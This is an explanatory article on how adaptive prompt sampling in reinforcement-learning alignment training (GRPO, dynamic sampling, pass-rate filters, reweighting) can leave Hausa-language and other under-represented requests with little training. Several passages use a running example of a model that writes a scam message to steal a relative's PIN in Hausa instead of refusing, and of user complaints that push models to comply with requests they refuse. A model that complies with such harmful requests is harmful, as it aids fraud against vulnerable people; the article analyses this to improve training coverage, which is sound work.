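# Which user requests adaptive prompt sampling leaves out of alignment training

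## How prompts are chosen for alignment training

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. After pretraining, it continues text well but is still poor at answering people. Developers then use alignment training to teach it to be helpful, refuse harmful requests and follow stated preferences. They train it on prompts, which are example requests of the sort users make. Developers cannot train on every request their users will send, so they have to choose which prompts to include.

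Many developers now leave much of the choice of training prompts to adaptive prompt sampling. This method selects prompts for the next round of training based on the current model's results on them, such as how often it answers correctly or how widely its scores vary. It can save a great deal of computation. It can also mean that nobody decides how much training goes to Hausa, farming questions, or users in a particular country. The selection rule determines those amounts, and some people's requests may get very little training.

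### From a pool of prompts to a trained model

The prompt pool is the full set of requests from which developers draw training batches. Pools can be small. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used 33,000 prompts to train its scoring model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage at the end. Tülu 3, a later open model, used about 10,000 in its last reinforcement learning stage. Both models' figures come from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

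Prompts usually come from a mix of paid writers, user traffic and other models. For example, the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists training data from data-labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

Any of these sources can leave people out. Paid writers produce what their contract specifies, so if it doesn't mention Hausa, they will probably write no prompts in Hausa. User chats enter the pool only under certain conditions. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, chats may be used in training if the user submits feedback or a bug report, or otherwise allows it, so people who do none of these are missing. Synthetic prompts are generated from seed examples. The Alpaca dataset, one of the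 datasets that *Value Drifts* (2025) uses to study how training changes a model's values, grew from 175 human-written examples to about 52,000 when an OpenAI model generated more like them. Anything absent from the original 175 had to come from that model. Outsiders can rarely check the mixture of sources. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment of Anthropic's summary, points out that the summary lists neither the services that supplied the user data nor the models that generated the synthetic data.

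Next the developer needs a way to score answers. For arithmetic or code a verifier will often do, that is, a program that checks whether the answer is right. Most everyday requests have no such check, so developers collect preference data. An annotator, or another model, reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. From many such pairs a reward model learns to give any response a single number, r. The usual formula, which carries the names of Bradley and Terry, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

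P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even split, and when A leads by 2, it predicts that A wins about 88 times in 100. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. As Lambert notes, the chosen response only has to be better than the one it was compared with, so it may still be incorrect. A reward model with hardly any Hausa in its preference data will still score a Hausa answer, but the score may be a very poor measure of the answer's quality.

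Then the loop starts. The current model writes several responses, or rollouts, to each prompt in the batch. The verifier or reward model scores them, an update makes the better ones more likely, and the updated model writes the next set. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the rollouts on one prompt only with each other. Each rollout gets an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

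Suppose the model writes eight responses to a prompt, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each wrong one roughly −0.58. The update makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens if all eight are correct. A set of responses with identical rewards is called a zero-variance group, and it becomes more likely as the pass rate, the share of responses that count as correct or acceptable, nears 0 or 1.

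### Choosing by performance

Under uniform sampling, every prompt in the pool is equally likely to be drawn, so a language with 2 percent of the prompts gets about 2 percent of the draws, however well the model handles it. This is easy to reason about but wasteful, because rollouts take up much of the training time, and a group of rollouts that teaches the model nothing still uses its full share. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which rollouts took about 70 percent, 85 percent and, with long outputs, over 90 percent of the time in a training step. The paper's own tests found lower shares, 49 percent for ordinary responses and 58 percent for longer ones.

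The simplest way to save compute is to filter the prompts once, before training starts. Developers have the model answer each prompt several times, 16 for instance, and keep only the prompts it gets right between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Lambert lists several well-known models whose makers did some version of this. The set of prompts then stays fixed while the model changes, so a prompt that was removed because it was too hard at the start may be suitably difficult a week later but no longer available.

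Adaptive prompt sampling repeats the selection during training. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses nearly the purest form of the rule, estimating the model's accuracy on every prompt in the dataset at each step and selecting the prompts with accuracy closest to 0.5. *S3AC* (2026) selects prompts before any rollouts are generated, using a critic, a companion network that predicts how well the model will do. Compared with uniform sampling, this moved training towards prompts with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8.

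*Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model for businesses, describes a method that selects prompts after the rollouts are generated. It discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, then fills the batch by repeating the remaining prompts, starting with those that have the highest pass rates. Prompts that the model has nearly mastered therefore get extra training. The rules differ in which prompts they target, but all of them reduce training on prompts at either extreme of difficulty.

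Much of this work concerns mathematics and code, where right and wrong answers are fairly clear. Gholipour and colleagues limit their survey to reasoning but say many of the techniques apply elsewhere. *SPARD* (2026) applies the idea to alignment on everyday requests. It builds a self-paced curriculum, and its data include 5,760 samples from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Another model sorted the samples into creative writing, text transformation, coding and factual questions. These categories describe only the type of task, so they would look the same if Hausa requests disappeared from all four.

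### Absent, unselected or wrongly scored

Tens of millions of people speak Hausa, mostly in Nigeria and Niger, but the language has comparatively little digital text. Suppose two users write to a model in Hausa. One asks how to keep weevils out of stored cowpeas, and the other asks for a text message that will trick an elderly relative into revealing her bank PIN. A well-aligned model replies to both in Hausa, helping the first user and refusing the second. Training can neglect either request in three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

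The request may be absent from the pool. Perhaps no contractor wrote anything like it and no Hausa speaker agreed to share a chat, or a cleaning step removed it. *Value Drifts* kept only the English part of WildChat, which is reasonable for an experiment but would have consequences in a product. The cowpea answer then depends on what the model learned in pretraining and how much helpfulness carries over from other languages. The response to the PIN request depends on whether refusals learned in English carry over too. Changing the sampler wouldn't help, because it can only draw on what the pool contains, so someone would have to collect the missing prompts.

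A request may also be in the pool but seldom or never be sampled. If the model's Hausa is weak and all eight of its cowpea answers are bad, the pass rate is zero, and a rule that favors intermediate pass rates skips the prompt. The PIN request is more troubling. If the model refuses all eight times, skipping the prompt does little harm. But if it writes the scam message all eight times, the rewards also have no variance and the same rule skips the prompt, even though alignment training exists to correct such failures.

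When a reward model gives graded scores, exact ties are rare, so GRPO nearly always has some spread in the scores to divide by. Dividing by a very small spread turns very small differences into full-sized advantages, and Lambert describes the resulting bias towards prompts with little variation in reward. If the reward model barely distinguishes between Hausa answers, those differences could be mostly noise.

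Adaptive sampling can give Hausa prompts either less or more training than uniform sampling does. Early in training, the model may fail on Hausa prompts too often for the rule to select them. Later, once it answers nearly all the English prompts correctly, the Hausa prompts may be the ones with middling pass rates, and an adaptive rule would then select them more often. Much depends on whether the sampler can return to a skipped prompt. Gholipour and colleagues warn that once a prompt is permanently removed, nobody can detect a later decline in performance on it, and some of the methods they survey re-estimate or replay prompts for that reason. No study appears to have measured how often an adaptive sampler in a large training run picks each language or group of users, so the direction of the effect has only been inferred so far.

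The remaining possibility is that the request comes up often enough but its replies get the wrong scores. A reward model trained mostly on English comparisons might rate a smooth reply in English above a correct one in plain Hausa. It might also give the scam message a high score for being polite and complete. The position paper *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI* (2026) describes safety work outside English as less extensive, with translated datasets and smaller pools of raters, so such errors could easily go uncorrected there.

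User feedback also has faults. *WildReward* (2026), which trains a reward model on what people type after they get a response, sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat. About 82 percent of the follow-ups were neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. Some of the negative ones were complaints about correct refusals. A model trained to satisfy those complaints learns to comply with requests it should refuse, and selecting those prompts more often strengthens the error.

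A successful request for a scam message in Hausa is, by itself, weak evidence about how training prompts were chosen. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cites emerging evidence that safety performance can degrade outside English. It also says the cause is unclear and could lie in the underlying model, in the separate classifiers that screen traffic after release, or in both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately.

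### Coverage, compared with what?

Coverage means how well the prompts in training represent the requests of a stated population of users. A coverage figure is close to meaningless unless the population is stated. Suppose Hausa speakers make up 1 percent of the people a company hopes to serve and 0.2 percent of its current users, and send 0.05 percent of the requests in its logs. If 0.1 percent of training prompts are in Hausa, that is a tenth of the language's share among the people the company hopes to serve, half its share among current users and twice its share of logged requests. The company could therefore correctly report that it over-represents Hausa if it used logged requests as the baseline.

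Chat logs are the most convenient measure of what users ask for, and probably the worst. WildChat is among the best public logs, and its contributors agreed to publication in exchange for free access to a chatbot. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses a version with one million conversations, collected through the developer site Hugging Face between April 2023 and May 2024. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) draws on a later version with 4.8 million conversations. It classes 10.8 percent of the prompts it examined as requests for stories, and 43.5 percent of those as explicit. These figures describe WildChat's contributors and are not a safe estimate of the demand for fiction among people in general.

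Current users are a better basis, but the reasoning is circular. If a model answers badly in Hausa, Hausa speakers stop using it or write in English, and the low usage of Hausa then seems to justify the lack of training. Counting all speakers of a language avoids this problem but includes people who have no internet connection or no interest in using the model.

The number of people who speak a language is also a poor guide to how much text exists in it. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 mixes the two measures. It lists English, Chinese, French and Spanish as examples of languages with many speakers, then Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of "comparably lower volumes", although Korean has tens of millions of speakers and Breton very few. It doesn't state what share of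 the text is in each language.

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even high-resource non-English languages, which have plentiful text, received minimal attention. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), an overview for researchers and policymakers, describes a large gap in models' capability and safety between a few globally dominant languages and many others.

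For the cowpea question, the fairest comparison is arguably with the Hausa speakers who would use the model if it worked well for them. The amount of training that the PIN request deserves seems to depend more on how badly the model fails than on how many people would ever ask, because a fraudster who discovers that refusals fail in Hausa can use a translation tool to write the request.

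## What the selection rules do to the mix of prompts

Under GRPO, a prompt changes the model only when its rollouts receive different rewards. How often that happens depends on the pass rate and the number of rollouts, so a short formula can show which prompts will tend to drop out of training. With a few assumptions, it also shows what happens to prompts in a language the model handles poorly. Most of the experiments behind the rules below used mathematics or logic problems, so the conclusions about languages and harmful requests are inferences from the formulas.

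### When all the rollouts agree

Suppose the model has a pass rate of p on a prompt and writes G rollouts independently of each other. The chance that all G are correct is p multiplied by itself G times, or p^G. The chance that all G are wrong is (1 − p)^G. These two outcomes exclude each other, so their chances add up:

P(zero-variance group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight rollouts, the chance of a zero-variance group, in which every rollout gets the same score, is 0.8 percent at a pass rate of 0.5, 17 percent at 0.2, 43 percent at 0.1 and 85 percent at 0.02. The chance rises in the same way as the pass rate approaches 1, so a prompt that the model gets right 98 percent of the time also produces a zero-variance group 85 percent of the time. At a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1, every group has zero variance, however many rollouts the model writes.

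A unanimous group gives no update because GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which leaves nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact size of the update when k of the G rollouts are correct:

update = (√(k(G − k)) / G) × (average push towards the correct rollouts − average push towards the wrong ones)

A "push" here is the change in the model's parameters that would make a given response more likely. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 when four of eight rollouts are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when none or all are. A single success in eight therefore still produces a fairly strong update. When the pass rate is low, however, most groups contain no correct rollouts and so produce no update.

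When all of a prompt's rollouts get the same reward, they give no training signal because each reward is compared with the group average. A different reference point would remove this problem. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) study the advantage 2r − 1, which gives every correct rollout +1 and every wrong one −1 regardless of the rest of the group. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, training then makes all of them less likely. This worked much better than group averaging in their tests with small groups, but the selection rules in this section mostly assume the group average.

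Zero-variance groups are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems that includes the results of 64 attempts at each problem by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They calculated that with eight rollouts per problem, 44 percent of the problems would produce no update. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43 percent. For 11.2 percent of the problems, all 64 attempts had the same result.

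An average pass rate can badly understate the share of groups that are unanimous and so provide no training signal. Nie and colleagues measured an average of 0.325 for one model on grade-school mathematics. If every prompt had that pass rate, 56 percent of groups of two would be unanimous. The actual share was 90 percent, because the model never solved 57.5 percent of the prompts and always solved 22.5 percent. The chance of a unanimous group is lowest at a pass rate of one half and rises faster and faster towards either extreme, so for a given average, any spread in pass rates raises the share of unanimous groups.

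### Dynamic sampling in a pool of two languages

The best-known response to these wasted groups comes from *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance, Tsinghua University and others on an open training system for mathematics. Its dynamic sampling keeps a prompt only if

0 < k < G

The trainer draws more prompts than it needs, generates several rollouts for each, and discards any prompt whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. It repeats this until the batch is full. Discarded prompts stay in the pool and may be drawn again. In DAPO's experiments, a batch held 512 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

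To see what this does to a language, take a pool that is 90 percent English and 10 percent Hausa. Assume that the model's pass rate is 0.5 on every English prompt and 0.02 on every Hausa prompt, and that it writes eight rollouts to each. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

English: 0.90 × (1 − 0.5^8 − 0.5^8) = 0.893

Hausa: 0.10 × (1 − 0.02^8 − 0.98^8) = 0.0149

Hausa share of useful groups = 0.0149 / (0.0149 + 0.893) = 1.6 percent

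Hausa accounts for a tenth of the prompts but only about a sixtieth of the groups the model can learn from. Its share of the total update is probably even smaller, because nearly all of the useful Hausa groups contain just one success. Bay and Yearick's formula gives a share of about 1.2 percent, assuming the contrast between right and wrong answers is equally large in both languages. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would lower that to 0.9 percent.

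The Hausa share is 1.6 percent with or without the filter, so the filter is not the cause. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) proves that dynamic sampling leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and only makes the step larger, because the discarded groups contribute zero. In a batch of 256 prompts drawn uniformly from the example pool, about 232 groups would be useful, and fewer than four of those would be in Hausa. Dynamic sampling would replace the other 24 with useful groups in the same proportions, giving Hausa slightly more training per batch.

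Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) seem to disagree in *Reinforce-Ada*, warning that a model never learns to solve difficult prompts if the trainer keeps discarding them for lack of a correct answer. Both points hold. Discarding a unanimous group loses nothing in that update, but the trainer then spends its next rollouts on a fresh prompt, usually an English one, when more attempts at the Hausa prompt might have produced a correct answer. The mix also depends on how the trainer replaces discarded prompts. The Yuan3.0 Flash method refills its batch by repeating the surviving prompts with the highest pass rates. In this example those would be English, so the Hausa share would fall.

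The 1.6 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed pass rate. If the model gets Hausa prompts right 20 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, Hausa's share of useful groups rises to 8.5 percent, not far below its share of the pool. This is the highest share possible with an average pass rate of 20 percent, because it assumes that every Hausa prompt has the same pass rate. If half of the Hausa prompts had a pass rate of 2 percent and the other half 38 percent, the share would be 5.9 percent. If the model always solved a fifth of them and never solved the rest, the share would be zero.

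The English pass rate matters just as much. Suppose the model improves to 95 percent correct in English but stays at 20 percent in Hausa. Two thirds of the English groups are then unanimous, and Hausa's share of useful groups rises to 21.6 percent, more than double its share of the pool. This reversal happens only if the model sometimes answers Hausa prompts correctly.

Larger groups also raise the share of the weaker language, Hausa. At a pass rate of 0.02, its share goes from 1.6 percent with eight rollouts to 3.0 percent with 16 and 7.5 percent with 64. Bay and Yearick calculate how many rollouts a prompt needs for its average update to reach 95 percent of its size with unlimited rollouts. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 needs 11, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 needs 69. A fixed group size of 8 or 16 therefore suits prompts of middling difficulty.

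### Rules that aim for the middle

Dynamic sampling spends compute on rollouts that it then discards. Many newer methods predict the pass rate first and generate rollouts only for prompts that look promising. This selection does change the direction of training.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, train a small text model alongside the main one to predict each prompt's pass rate, written p̂. They keep a prompt if

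0.2 ≤ p̂ ≤ 0.8

This rule also excludes many prompts that could teach the model something. At a pass rate of 0.1, 57 percent of groups of eight would still be useful, and the rule skips all of them. In the example pool, Hausa prompts, which have a pass rate of 0.02, fall from 1.6 percent of useful groups to none. Zhao and colleagues leave the filter off for the first 100 training steps because the early estimates are noisy enough to exclude valuable prompts. If the small model is poor at Hausa, its estimates for Hausa prompts might stay noisy for much longer, though nobody appears to have tested this.

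Another approach ranks prompts by their distance from a pass rate of one half. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, give each prompt the score

u = −(p̂ − 0.5)²

and add a bonus for batches whose prompts differ from each other and from the previous batch. Without the bonus, a ranking like this can shut out Hausa even at a pass rate of 0.2, because the trainer fills the batch with English prompts at 0.5 before it gets that far down the list. The bonus might bring some Hausa back. That would depend on how much weight it has and on whether the numerical representation of the prompts places Hausa far from English.

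Other samplers give every prompt some chance of being drawn but favor those with pass rates near the middle. Okonkwo and colleagues describe methods based on p(1 − p), on its square root, and on a bell curve centered on 0.5. Some of these methods transform the scores further before sampling. The table shows the results of applying each rule without those transformations to the example pool, with eight rollouts per prompt. The results assume that the sampler knows the pass rates exactly and that each language has enough prompts to fill a batch.

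| Rule | Formula | English 0.5, Hausa 0.02 | English 0.5, Hausa 0.2 | English 0.95, Hausa 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws, with or without dynamic sampling | equal weight | 1.6% | 8.5% | 21.6% |
| Fixed band | keep if 0.2 ≤ p ≤ 0.8 | 0% | 8.5% | 100% |
| Closest to one half first | highest −(p − 0.5)² | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Weighted draws | p(1 − p) | 0.1% | 5.6% | 48% |
| Weighted draws | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.5% | 6.9% | 34% |
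| Weighted draws, bell curve | exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2 × 0.35²)) | 0.6% | 6.1% | 30% |

*Hausa's share of useful groups when Hausa makes up 10 percent of the pool.*

Real pools would give less extreme results, since pass rates vary within each language and the estimates contain errors. Still, none of the other rules gives Hausa a larger share than uniform sampling does in the first two columns, and all of them do in the last. Favoring prompts with middling pass rates moves Hausa's share in the same direction as the unanimity formula, but further.

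Okonkwo and colleagues have a more general way to put this, which is that every sampler defines an objective. They describe each prompt q by ψ = arcsin √p instead of by p, because GRPO's updates are nearly even on that scale. Let w(ψ) be the inclusion probability, which is the chance that the sampler includes a prompt at that position in an update. The expected update g from all the prompts together is then

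Σ w(ψ_q) E[g_q] = ∇ Σ F(ψ_q), where F(ψ) = 2 ∫₀^ψ w(u) ω(u) du

The symbol ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase, and ω is a correction for group size that shrinks to zero where nearly all groups are unanimous. Training moves the model towards a higher total of F, and F rises most steeply at the pass rates that the sampler selects most often. Choosing prompts more often at some pass rate has the same effect as giving more weight to progress there.

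With uniform sampling, F is roughly 2 arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate, so progress at any level increases it. With a sampler that concentrates on pass rates near one half, the total is close to a count of the prompts the model gets right more often than not. Raising a Hausa prompt's pass rate from 0.02 to 0.10 would be a fivefold improvement for the person asking, but it hardly changes that count, whereas raising an English prompt's pass rate from 0.45 to 0.55 does change it. A developer who picks such a sampler for speed also picks a trade-off between the two languages, possibly without knowing it.

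The mathematics doesn't require a target pass rate of one half. Okonkwo and colleagues' sampler moves towards harder prompts as long as the predicted waste stays small. It settled at a pass rate of about 0.29 with eight rollouts and about 0.18 with 16. These lower targets would suit a language with a pass rate of 0.2 much better than a fixed target of 0.5 would, but they would still do little for a language at 0.02.

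The proof assumes that training on one prompt has no effect on any other, which Okonkwo and colleagues list as a limitation. This limitation is large for languages, because training on English may well improve the model's Hausa, and the Hausa prompts could then move into the favored range without much training on them. How much the skipped language suffers depends on how much improvement carries over, which can't be determined from the selection formula.

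### Low scores, wide spreads and uncertain answers

When a reward model scores the rollouts, there is no pass rate, and developers need other signals. Two common ones are the average score on a prompt and the variance of its scores:

r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

s² = ((r₁ − r̄)² + … + (r_G − r̄)²) / G

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of how it trained models for social chat, describes selecting user prompts whose responses get low scores or have high variance. The stated aim is to target the model's weaknesses.

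If rewards are only 0 or 1, the average reward is the pass rate p and the variance is p(1 − p), so selecting for high variance again favors prompts with middling pass rates. Selecting for the lowest average favors prompts with the lowest pass rates, where Hausa would be heavily over-represented in this example. Under GRPO, though, most of the resulting groups would contain responses with identical rewards, which provide no training signal. Graded scores avoid exact ties, so a rule that favors low scores could then give a language the model handles poorly much more training than its share of the pool.

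It may not do so for the right reason, because average scores are hard to compare across languages. The Bradley–Terry formula for training a reward model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding 3 points to every response to a Hausa prompt would leave its predictions unchanged. The preference data therefore don't determine whether Hausa answers should score higher or lower overall than English ones. A reward model might give Hausa answers low scores because the text is unfamiliar, or high scores for an equally bad reason, and a rule based on averages would act on those scores either way.

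Variance within a prompt doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the reward model being able to tell good Hausa answers from bad ones. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reinforcement learning stage. They generate n responses to a prompt, use a reward model to estimate the chance that each would beat each of the others, and measure how far those chances lie from an even split:

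PVar = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ (P(i preferred to j) − ½)², summed over all ordered pairs of different responses

They prove that when the model being trained supplies the preferences itself, the DPO update from a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance. In practice they estimate the variance with an outside reward model, and note that the estimate is only as reliable as that model.

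Suppose the reward model scores a correct answer to the cowpea question 2 points above an incorrect one in English, but only 0.2 points above it in Hausa, because it handles Hausa poorly. The estimated chance that the better answer wins is then 88 percent in English and 55 percent in Hausa. PVar is about 0.145 for the English version and 0.0025 for the Hausa version, nearly 60 times smaller, although the two pairs of answers differ equally in quality. A rule that keeps the prompts with the highest variance would drop the Hausa one. If the reward model instead scored Hausa erratically, the random scores would also have variance, so the rule would select many Hausa prompts and the model would be trained on noise.

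Entropy is a signal that needs no scores at all. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, the word or piece of a word that it writes next. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which π(v) is the probability of the token v at step t and the sum covers the whole vocabulary:

H_t = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

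The entropy of a response is the average of H_t over its tokens. It is near zero when the model is almost certain of each token, and higher when several continuations are plausible. Computing it requires a finished response, but a trainer can estimate it beforehand from the entropy of the prompt, which takes less computation. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) grouped 2,048 prompts by their entropy and found that the average entropy of the responses rose roughly linearly with that of the prompts.

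A rule that prefers high entropy would probably oversample Hausa if the model is uncertain about its wording there. But a model can perform badly and still have low entropy, for example if it confidently gives the same wrong advice about weevils or always gives a fluent stock answer in English. Tokenization could also lower the average entropy per token, because systems built mainly on English text tend to break words in other languages into more pieces, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to guess.

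Most of these rules have the most trouble with harmful requests that the model never refuses. Guo and colleagues give "How to hack a computer?" as an example of a high-variance prompt, since the responses range from harmful instructions to proper refusals. The responses vary in this way only while the model sometimes refuses. If all eight rollouts comply with the PIN request in Hausa, a verifier gives them identical rewards and nothing corrects the behavior. A reward model may give them slightly different scores, but those scores only rank one scam message above another. GRPO would then make the highest-scoring message more likely, with no refusal among the rollouts to reinforce.

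A rule that selects prompts with low scores would at least keep choosing this one, provided the reward model scored the scam messages low for being harmful. The fixed reference that Nie and colleagues study might also make all eight messages less likely. Neither method would give the model a better response to learn from, and no paper named here tests either one on harmful requests.

### Skipped for now or removed for good

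Under dynamic sampling, a Hausa prompt that fails today can come back tomorrow. Other methods make some of their exclusions permanent. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, use a method that does both. They calculate ρ, the share of a prompt's rollouts that earn the highest reward in the group, and apply two tests:

use the prompt in this update if 0 < ρ ≤ 0.5

remove the prompt permanently if ρ > 0.8

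The first test excludes prompts only temporarily, and Zhang and Stratos expect prompts to move in and out of the range as the model improves. The second is meant for problems the model has mastered, and it removes the need to check them again.

With eight rollouts, seven successes are enough to remove a prompt, and the model can reach seven by luck. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.7 gets seven or eight correct answers on about 26 percent of its visits, so many such prompts will leave the pool while the model still fails on them three times in ten. The rule as written also permanently removes a prompt if all eight answers fail in the same way, because they all tie for the highest reward and ρ equals 1. This is presumably unintended, since the paper describes the rule as one for easy prompts, but a developer who applied it literally to a multilingual pool could delete most of the Hausa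 prompts in the first pass.

Removing mastered prompts, if done as intended, takes out English prompts first and leaves a growing share of Hausa ones. The greater risk is to behavior that needs continued training, such as refusing the PIN request in Hausa, because later training on helpfulness could weaken the refusal once the prompt has been removed.

Prompts can also be excluded permanently even when no rule requires it. Methods that predict pass rates from past results learn about a prompt mainly by sampling it. Qu and colleagues point out that rarely sampled prompts have outdated estimates or almost none. If a Hausa prompt fails in the first hour, its estimated pass rate stays near zero and the sampler avoids it, so no new result corrects the estimate even if the model's Hausa improves.

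Okonkwo and colleagues deal with this by letting the uncertainty about a prompt grow while the prompt goes unsampled, which gradually widens the range in which the sampler will consider it. Qu and colleagues share information between prompts, so that results on some prompts update the estimates for similar ones. For a small language, sharing could help or hurt. A few successes in Hausa might lead the sampler to consider hundreds of other Hausa prompts again, or a few early failures might lead it to rate the whole language as too hard.

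### Repairing a low chance of inclusion

Survey statisticians have a standard method for samples in which some people were more likely to be chosen than others. It goes back to work by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson in 1952. Each observation counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a person who had a 1 in 100 chance of being in the sample stands for 100 people. For training prompts, write g for the update that a prompt would give and π for its inclusion probability:

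estimated total = Σ g / π, summed over the prompts that the sampler selected

A prompt enters this sum with probability π and then contributes g / π, so on average it contributes π × g / π = g, the same as if the trainer had used every prompt. If a sampler draws Hausa prompts at a tenth of the normal rate, giving each one ten times the weight removes the bias.

The correction increases the variance of the estimate, which depends on fewer prompts with larger weights. For a single prompt, the variance is g²(1 − π)/π, where π is the inclusion probability. This equals g² when π is 0.5 and 99g² when π is 0.01. In practice, a developer would probably limit the weights and accept some remaining bias.

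Reweighting can't correct for a prompt whose inclusion probability is zero. The prompt never enters the sum, so there is nothing to multiply, and extra weight on other prompts can't supply what this one would have taught. The probability is zero for every prompt outside a fixed band, every prompt that is permanently removed, and every request that was never in the pool. A floor that guarantees every language a minimum number of draws would keep the probability above zero for prompts that are in the pool.

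Even a floor doesn't help if the groups remain unanimous. The trainer can draw a Hausa prompt in every batch and multiply its update by a thousand, but a thousand times zero is still zero. Xiong and colleagues make this point by splitting a prompt's total weight into two parts:

total weight = sampling weight × gradient weight

The gradient weight only scales an update that the rollouts have already produced, while the sampling weight adds rollouts, which can produce an update where there was none. One version of the method makes the number of rollouts proportional to 1/√p̂ and applies the rest of the correction to the gradient. In the example pool, a Hausa prompt with p̂ = 0.02 would get 40 rollouts instead of 8, five times as many as an English prompt with p̂ = 0.5. The Hausa prompt's chance of producing a useful group would rise from 15 percent to 55 percent.

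This only works if the estimate of the pass rate is above zero. A method that tries a hard prompt a few times, sees no success and records a pass rate of zero will either divide by zero or give up on the prompt. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by adding a few imaginary results to the real ones:

p̂ = (successes + α) / (rollouts + α + β)

For example, if α and β are both 1, a prompt with no successes in eight rollouts gets an estimate of 0.1. Older results gradually count for less, so the estimate can follow the model as it changes.

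Many success rates that look like zero are small but positive. On one set of mathematics problems, Xiong and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 26.5 percent right on a single attempt, but solved 81.3 percent at least once in 256 attempts. The PIN request might be similar. If the model refuses it in Hausa once in 500 attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 1.6 percent chance of containing a refusal, and a group of 256 has about a 40 percent chance. If the model never refuses, more rollouts won't help under GRPO, and someone would have to write a refusal in Hausa and train the model on it directly.

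## Experiments that compare selection rules

The formulas show which prompts a selection rule favors, but not how good the trained model will be. Researchers test this by training copies of the same model on prompts chosen in different ways. Choosing at random does surprisingly well in many of these comparisons, although nearly all of them are in English or mathematics.

### Hard examples or representative ones

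*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) studies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers supplied with the prompts. The model generates no rollouts, so hard examples can't drop out for lack of a correct attempt. If choosing hard examples still works badly, there must be another reason.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions that test common sense and reading. Each run used between 1 and 75 percent of the examples. The researchers compared random selection with five scores for picking out the hardest examples. One was perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability, and another measures how much an example's gradients vary during training. The best score differed between datasets, and random selection was consistently competitive and often did best.

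Pandia and colleagues suspected that the hardest examples come from a narrow part of the dataset. To check, they used each model's internal representation of the examples to sort them into clusters. They then compared P(j), the share of the full dataset in cluster j, with Q(j), the share of the selected subset in that cluster:

divergence = ½ Σ P(j) log(P(j) / M(j)) + ½ Σ Q(j) log(Q(j) / M(j)), where M = (P + Q) / 2

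The divergence is zero when the subset has the same proportions as the full dataset, and with natural logarithms it can't exceed 0.69. Random subsets had the lowest average divergence in every setting. Across methods and subset sizes, higher divergence correlated with lower accuracy (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). This doesn't prove that poor coverage caused the lower accuracy. For instance, a subset of hard examples may also contain more mislabeled questions.

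A subset can also have excellent coverage by this measure while leaving out a small group entirely. Suppose Hausa makes up 10 percent of a dataset and has a cluster to itself. A subset that leaves out all the Hausa and keeps everything else in proportion has a divergence of only 0.036. If Hausa makes up 1 percent, the divergence is 0.0035.

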